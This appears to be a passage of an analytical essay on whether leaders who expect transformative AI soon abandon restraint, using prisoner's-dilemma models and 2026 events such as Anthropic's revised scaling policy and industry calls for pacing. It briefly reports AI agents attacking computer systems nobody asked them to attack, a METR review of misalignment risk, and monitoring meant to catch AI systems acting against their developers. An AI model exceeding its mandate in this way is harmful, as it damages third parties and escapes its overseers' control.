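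The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its title refers to the year the authors then thought most likely, though their medians were later. Over the following nine months, both forecasters moved their medians two to four years later. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, expectations of early transformative AI spread widely after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, but in the second half of 2025 the expected dates shifted to even later than before.

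In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

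Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply. In their November update, all of them expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4 percent even under their most aggressive model.

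The estimate of 1.7 depends heavily on METR's starting figure. If the overall speed-up is a factor of 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's own contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, as it is when METR includes other companies' models, AI's contribution is about 1.3. The new forecasts could be as temporary as the old ones.

Other researchers did not follow. Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026.

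Good forecasters change their minds when they see new evidence, and the AI Futures Project has stressed that it can't confidently predict a particular year. But a leader who relied on its forecasts could have reached opposite conclusions within a single year. If a breach has a temptation payoff of 9 and rivals would need a year to discover and answer it, then with a constant hazard, restraint requires a median of at least 2.4 years until dealings end. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was almost five years away. By November, the forecast was roughly even odds that AI surpassing top experts would arrive in little more than a year. If the leader thought its arrival would end all dealings, keeping the agreement would have made sense in January but not in November.

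Forecasts may also become less reliable as the end approaches. *AI 2027* treats the period after 2026 as much harder to predict, because by then AI has a large effect on the speed of AI research. It estimates that the changes it describes for 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a process that fills one year of the scenario could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

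Government advisers would face the same uncertainty in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned of intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within twelve months. In the next turn, a leading American company said it had already achieved it and asked the government for support.

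Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined the technology. Those who believed that the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercises didn't randomly assign participants to groups with more or less time, so they can't show that a shorter deadline caused the more aggressive advice. But participants with the same information did disagree about whether a decisive moment had arrived. The news came partly from a company that wanted public support, and participants had to judge whether its technical claims were true.

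### What insiders see first

People inside AI companies are best placed to recognise the end, because they can use models months before outsiders hear of them. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally, though overall that model was just slightly ahead of the company's Mythos 5.

Staff, regulators and rivals can't threaten a timely penalty if they don't know that time is running out. Their ignorance may keep cooperation going longer, as in the models of private knowledge, but it also leaves them unprepared when an insider defects.

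METR's assessment only partly narrowed the gap. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic explained that the redacted details might help other developers move faster. Evidence that would show a regulator that the endpoint was near could therefore also help a rival reach it sooner.

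Small differences in wording can matter when a company is close to a milestone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

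However, those who see the evidence first may not understand it. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff used the models, along with other indicators that could reveal progress sooner.

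Insiders might also miss a change in the models themselves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Both the company and its evaluators might therefore learn late that the models had become capable enough to be dangerous.

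An insider who sees the end coming can say so, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in September 2026 when he warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors. But outsiders may not believe it. Anthropic had earlier predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 percent. Outsiders have good reason to doubt such claims, since a company may gain investment or government help by persuading people it is close to a breakthrough.

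An independent evaluator can make the same news more credible and spread it more widely. On the day METR published its assessment, Scripps News carried an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Each rival could then assume the others had heard it too. Publication gives regulators and staff a better chance to act in time, but it also brings rivals closer to the shared knowledge that lets defection spread backward from the last move to earlier ones.

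### Acting too soon and acting too late

Suppose a leader breaks an agreement in what seems to be the last round, but ten more follow. With the usual payoffs, the leader gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the ten rounds, for a net loss of 18. A leader who fails to recognise a real last round misses a gain of only 2. With a temptation payoff of 21, breaking the agreement too early leads to a net loss of 2, while failing to recognise the last round means missing a gain of 18. A leader who cares only about personal gain should therefore wait when a breach would gain little and act quickly when it would gain a lot, even if the evidence that the round is the last is poor.

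Others may suffer far more from the leader's mistake. A company head who wrongly thinks a rival is about to win might release an unsafe system to get ahead, and the rival might then rush out its own. If neither had been close to a decisive lead, both would have given up a workable agreement and taken a serious risk for nothing.

Governments, staff and rivals can make the opposite pair of mistakes. Suppose that failing to stop a real decisive move would cost them 100, that acting in time would prevent the whole loss, and that a false alarm would cost F. They should act if the chance that the move is real is greater than

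F/(F + 100).

If acting means an inspection that causes a loss of 1, a chance of about 1 percent is enough. A temporary halt that causes a loss of 10 requires about 9 percent, and an attack on a rival's data centres that causes a loss of 100 requires more than 50 percent.

The harm from false alarms also adds up. Ten unnecessary halts would do as much harm as one missed takeover, and after several of them people might ignore the next warning. But waiting for proof is also risky if staff or officials are gradually losing influence, because they may be certain of the danger only after they have lost the means to stop it.

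Participants in the RAND exercises wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether artificial general intelligence would give its first developer a lasting advantage. That ability could help officials avoid some false alarms and catch some real dangers earlier, but they would need to see the systems companies were using internally before release.

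## Whether belief in short timelines weakens restraint

The case that short timelines weaken restraint has four premises:

1. The leader of an AI company is confident that transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. The main thing the leader would lose by breaking an agreement is later dealings.
3. The arrival of transformative AI will end those dealings.
4. No other motive, such as conscience or fear, is strong enough to hold the leader back.

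If all four are true, a leader who could gain by breaking an agreement will break it. The argument can hold even if the leader is wrong about the date, because temptation depends only on what the leader believes.

### A mistaken forecast

Suppose the true chance that transformative AI arrives is 2 percent a year, but two companies are both certain that it is 60 percent. Rounds last a year, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The companies can actually expect 0.98/0.02 = 49 later rounds, but they believe they can expect only 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, which is below the 1 needed to sustain the agreement. They therefore value keeping the agreement at 3/0.6 = 5 and breaking it at 5 + 0.67 = 5.67.

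Both companies therefore break the agreement at once. Counting the present round, their dealings last 50 years on average, so each gets about 50 when it could have had 150. Each gives up about 100 for what it thinks is an advantage of 0.67. The companies would discover their mistake as the years passed, but by then grim trigger would have locked them into defection.

### How sure a leader has to be

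The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts, which suggests that few forecasts of transformative AI justify this much certainty. Suppose a leader thinks the 60 percent hazard is probably right but gives some weight to the 2 percent hazard. The expected number of later rounds is a weighted average of 0.67 and 49. For restraint to be worthwhile, the leader must expect at least one later round if the temptation payoff is 5, and at least nine if it is 21.

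| Confidence in the 60% hazard | Expected later rounds | Keep the agreement if the temptation is 5? | If it is 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | No | No |
| 99% | 1.15 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 5.5 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 10.3 | Yes | Yes |

A 1 percent chance of a long future is enough to protect the agreement against the smaller temptation, because that future would contain so many rounds. Each uneventful year also makes the slow forecast more credible, which gives the leader more reason to cooperate.

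Ordinary impatience weakens this protection. A leader who values next year's payoffs 10 percent less than this year's would need to give the slow forecast a weight of a little over 6 percent to resist a temptation of 5. Even a leader certain of the slow forecast's 2 percent hazard would not resist a temptation of 21, because later rounds would be worth only about 7.5 present ones. Leaders may also plan around the single most likely date and ignore the unlikely long future that makes restraint worthwhile.

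The first premise is therefore hard to satisfy for modest breaches, which require near certainty that the end is close, but moderate confidence is sufficient if the gain is large enough.

### What a leader thinks the rival believes

A leader who expects decades of dealings can still have a reason to defect if they think a rival expects the end soon, but that reason may be weak. Suppose company A believes the hazard is 2 percent, but suspects that company B believes it is 60 percent and is about to break the agreement for good. If B would in fact have cooperated, A gets 150 by keeping the agreement and 54 by breaking it. If B does break it, keeping the agreement gets A 0 instead of 1 for one round. A should therefore keep the agreement even if it is 98 percent sure that B will not.

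Suspicion matters much more if betrayal does serious harm. If the betrayed company's payoff were −100 instead of 0, A should defect once it thought B more than 49 percent likely to defect. If the payoff were −1,000, a 9 percent likelihood would be enough.

Mistakes about what a rival expects tend to be self-confirming. Both companies may expect a long future, while each wrongly thinks the other expects the end within a year or two. Each breaks the agreement to protect itself, then takes the other's breach as proof that its suspicion was correct. A bad forecast of the technology would become clear after some uneventful years, but this misunderstanding could easily persist. A could even defect while knowing that B expects a long future, if it thought B suspected A of expecting a short one.

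What leaders say about timelines can affect restraint whether or not they believe it. A chief executive who tells investors that transformative AI is a year away also gives rivals evidence of how much the company values future dealings with them.

### Penalties that arrive at once

The second premise fails to the extent that a breach brings penalties before transformative AI can arrive. In the example of the mistaken forecast, a company gained 2 by breaking the agreement and expected to lose about 1.33 later. An immediate penalty of 0.67 would have offset the rest of the gain, and a 40 percent chance of losing 2 immediately would have more than offset it. If the temptation payoff were 21, the immediate penalty would have to be about 16.7.

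Staff can act within a short timeline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible that companies respond this way where researchers are scarce. The effect would weaken if AI systems replaced the recruits.

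Investors also react within days, though sometimes in ways that discourage restraint. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from September 2026, Martin noted that AI stocks fell in the week after several company heads called for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI had just postponed its offering. Martin thought the market gave the companies a strong incentive to keep going, even if they sincerely wanted to slow down.

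The law can set large penalties but is usually slow to impose them. A regulator with inspectors already inside a company could act faster than a court hearing a case after the event.

### Faster work and more frequent dealings

The third premise is that short timelines leave few dealings before the end, but AI may also make those dealings more frequent. Suppose a company has two years left and decides before each release whether to test the model properly. At four releases a year, it faces eight decisions. If AI helps it make twelve releases a year, it faces 24.

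The extra decisions strengthen restraint only if rivals can respond between them. With a yearly hazard of 60 percent, the companies would expect about 13 more rounds if rivals could respond to a breach within a month, but still only 0.67 if rivals took a year.

AI might also shorten the time it takes to respond to a breach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, describes a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such monitoring could find a breach in hours. Boards, courts and legislatures would then be the slow part of the response, and AI may do less to speed them up.

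### Conscience and the fear of catastrophe

A leader who keeps promises on principle has just as much reason to keep them when few rounds remain. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, a commitment that does not depend on the number of rounds left.

Moral conviction can also favour breaking an agreement. Leaders who think their own company is the most careful may feel obliged to win, and winning will seem more urgent the less time they think remains. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. A less scrupulous leader could use the same view to excuse many things, including breaking an agreement.

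The prospect of a shared catastrophe held both countries back in the RAND model, and fear of it may grow as the date approaches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

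For a leader with these fears, a shorter timeline makes a reputation less valuable and recklessness seem more dangerous. The four premises leave out the second effect, which matters unless the leader's fear is too weak to affect their choices. Which effect is stronger depends on how people behave.

### People who expected an end

Researchers have not observed leaders in quite this position, but they have studied other people who thought that time was running out.

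*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Ah Reum Kang and colleagues, 2017) examined about 270 million records of player actions in a test version of ArcheAge, an online fantasy game. The players knew that the developer would delete their characters when the test ended. As the date approached, they largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters. Most did not become hostile to one another, but a few outliers became more likely to kill other players' characters.

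The study is closer to a known endpoint than most field evidence, because all the players could expect the wipe. But killing a character does no lasting harm and brings the killer no lasting gain. The study's main lesson for AI may concern the outliers who killed other players. A few killers hardly matter in a game with thousands of players, but only a handful of people lead the most advanced AI companies. If each of five leaders independently had a 2 percent chance of reacting like the outliers, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 percent.

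Politicians in their last term are a better comparison in some ways, because they hold real power and know when they must give it up. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of Brazilian municipalities that the government chose by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who could not. The gap was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, which supports the idea that prompt and reliable punishment can partly replace concern for the future as a restraint. However, the mayors could expect the courts and the state to outlast them, which a leader who seized power with AI might not expect.

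Research on people who expect to die young suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Borowsky, Ireland and Resnick (2009) analysed a survey of more than 20,000 American adolescents in *Health Status and Behavioral Outcomes for Youth Who Anticipate a High Likelihood of Early Death*. Nearly 15 percent thought they had at least an even chance of dying before 35. This belief predicted later arrests and injuries from fighting, but such problems also predicted the belief. In *Might Not Be a Tomorrow*, Brezina, Tekin and Topalli (2009) found a similar link with crime, and young offenders they interviewed in Atlanta described living for the day. Many of these young people had grown up around violence, which could explain both their expectations and their conduct, and they had far less to lose than the heads of AI companies do.

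The fear of nuclear war resembles the fear of AI more closely, since it concerns an end that everyone would share. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, found evidence that Americans saved less when the threat of war seemed greater. Like people who neglect a character that is about to disappear, they invested less in a future they doubted they would see, but saving less harms nobody else and breaks no promise.

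The evidence that people lose interest in long-term projects is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally stop behaving decently. The Brazilian mayors are the clearest case of powerful people behaving worse near a known end, and they differed from each other only in degree.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Events in 2026 provide a more direct, though messy, test. Early that year, one leading company loosened a promise to restrain itself. Later, most leading companies called for restraint across the industry.

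Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which referred to having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

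Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. Anthropic also publishes safety goals for itself and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

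Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Competition also played a part. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" alongside the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

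These reasons concern the disadvantage of holding back while rivals keep racing. In the earlier examples, this is the payoff of 0 for the company that cooperates alone. None of the reasons is that promises will stop mattering because dealings will soon end. A shorter timeline could have made the disadvantage seem more urgent, but Anthropic might have made the same change if it had expected the race to last for decades.

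The later version of the policy describes the problem in almost the same terms as the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but said it wanted to be prepared. It also adopted commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations. This is conditional cooperation, but unlike a player using tit for tat, who cooperates on the first move, Anthropic wants assurance before it begins.

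Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. One important difference from defection in the models is that Anthropic announced the change, which let rivals, staff and critics respond immediately. A company that secretly ignored its promise would have gained time before anyone reacted.

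### The calls for slower development

By the summer, people across the industry were asking for help to slow down together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's June proposal for a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile agreements. Anthropic said all the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed.

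In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

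Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Common knowledge could affect restraint in two opposite ways. The statement made it public that many insiders thought a decisive change might be near, which could weaken restraint among people playing a prisoner's dilemma. It also made public that they wanted to slow down together, which would make mutual restraint easier if each company would hold back as long as the others did.

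Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the others depended on rivals and governments.

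Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. In the evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work.

The agreement had limits. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman said progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more.

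### What companies did next

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) described the pause in general releases and the transfer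 of staff. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) had earlier reported that the company promised to publish a policy framework. The table separates what companies had done by the end of November from what they had only promised or proposed.

| Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Later start to training Anthropic's next models | In effect, from November to at least January |
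| No general release of new frontier models by Anthropic | In effect until its filters against misuse improve |
| Transfer of Anthropic staff to safety and security work | Dozens moved, and more than 100 others moving |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Begun at Anthropic; OpenAI has committed to it |
| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment |
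| Anthropic's policy framework on the pace of development | Promised by 15 January 2027 |
| Federal law with a speed limit | Requested from Congress |
| Limits on AI shared with China | Proposed |

The delay in training seems to be the most burdensome of these measures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. But better protection against theft also serves the company's own interests, and a rival that expected spies to steal its model might accept the same delay without any concern for the public.

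Among the other measures, the pause in general releases, which Eadicicco (2026) covered in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, limits misuse by customers but leaves the company free to use its models internally. The 14-day wait does restrict internal use. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every four months, the wait would keep the latest one out of capabilities research about 12 percent of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model during the wait.

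None of this restored the earlier promise. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. The company had voluntarily slowed down once and said it would extend the delay if necessary, but it had not committed to pausing in general.

There is also no sign yet that the industry has slowed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, based on evidence from mid-August to late October. That period included Amodei's first essay but ended before the November delay took effect, so the finding cannot show whether the later measures worked.

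### Explanations for the change

Sceptics attribute the calls for pacing to motives other than a change of heart. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control) or an "election-season psyop".

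Karpf (2026) developed the first suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. All the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already followed many of the practices it wanted to make compulsory and could revise them when they became inconvenient. Anthropic did go public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

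Some of Amodei's later positions fit this explanation less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both points but objected to the broader strategy of Anthropic racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead others towards better safety practices.

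The election can explain some of the timing. The September statements came 51 days before the congressional midterms, when legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly committing to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid rules it had not helped to write. But Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, the employees made their request in July, and the training delay became public after the vote. A campaign aimed only at the election would have had less reason to continue by then, although Lotz noted that calls for new restrictions were still growing as power in Washington was about to shift. This timing is evidence against the election being the whole explanation, but not against political pressure more generally.

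Martin offered a third explanation, that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma and will not slow down without assurance that rivals won't exploit it. This fits both the February policy change and the September statements. In February Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise that bound only itself, and in September it asked for limits that would bind everyone. A company would do both if it consistently preferred mutual restraint to a race, and a race to holding back alone. The November delay goes a little further, because Anthropic accepted it without any matching step from its rivals.

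Concern about catastrophe is much harder to distinguish in the record from a wish to preserve a lead. Either motive could make a leading company ask for rules that slow its competitors and guard its models more closely. A long, expensive delay that continued while a rival overtook the company would be better evidence of concern, but six weeks is too short to provide it.

The events of 2026 also cannot show what belief in short timelines did by itself, because political pressure and commercial competition changed at about the same time as the agents' attacks and the arrival of much more capable models. There was no comparable group of leaders who had the same technology but expected it to take decades to become transformative. The year does contradict the strongest version of the claim, that leaders who think the end is near stop seeking agreements, since several of them sought one more actively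 than before. However, their proposals depended on cooperation between companies and to some extent on regulation, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed, so it remains unclear how much restraint they would show if either failed.

### Public calls and private plans

Public support for pacing is even weaker evidence about whether a leader would secretly try to seize power. A leader who planned to defect would also want rivals to slow down, since defecting gains the most when rivals cooperate. Honest and dishonest leaders therefore both have reason to support pacing publicly. If they are equally likely to do so, a leader's support should not change anyone's estimate of whether that leader is honest.

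An action that requires a sacrifice may reveal slightly more. If one leader in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous leader is half as likely as an honest one to accept a six-week delay, then seeing a leader accept the delay would lower the chance that they are dangerous from 10 percent to about 5 percent. But the delay would be a small sacrifice for someone who meant to wait for better odds anyway, and might even help that person gain trust.

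Limits on a leader's own power are a more direct test of this. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, companies restrict and monitor insiders so that nobody can get around the rules on using their models, "up to and including the company's CEO". Constantin notes that Anthropic said this autumn that it had reached its threshold for such acceleration. By Anthropic's own standard, these controls are now due, but they are among the recommendations it does not unconditionally promise to follow.

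Embedded evaluators could help enforce such limits if they were independent of the person they were watching, but Karpf doubts that they would be. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them, under threat of heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would be there by invitation, and might hope for a much better paid job with the company later. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Evaluators whom a chief executive can send away may catch careless mistakes, but they are a poor defence against the chief executive.
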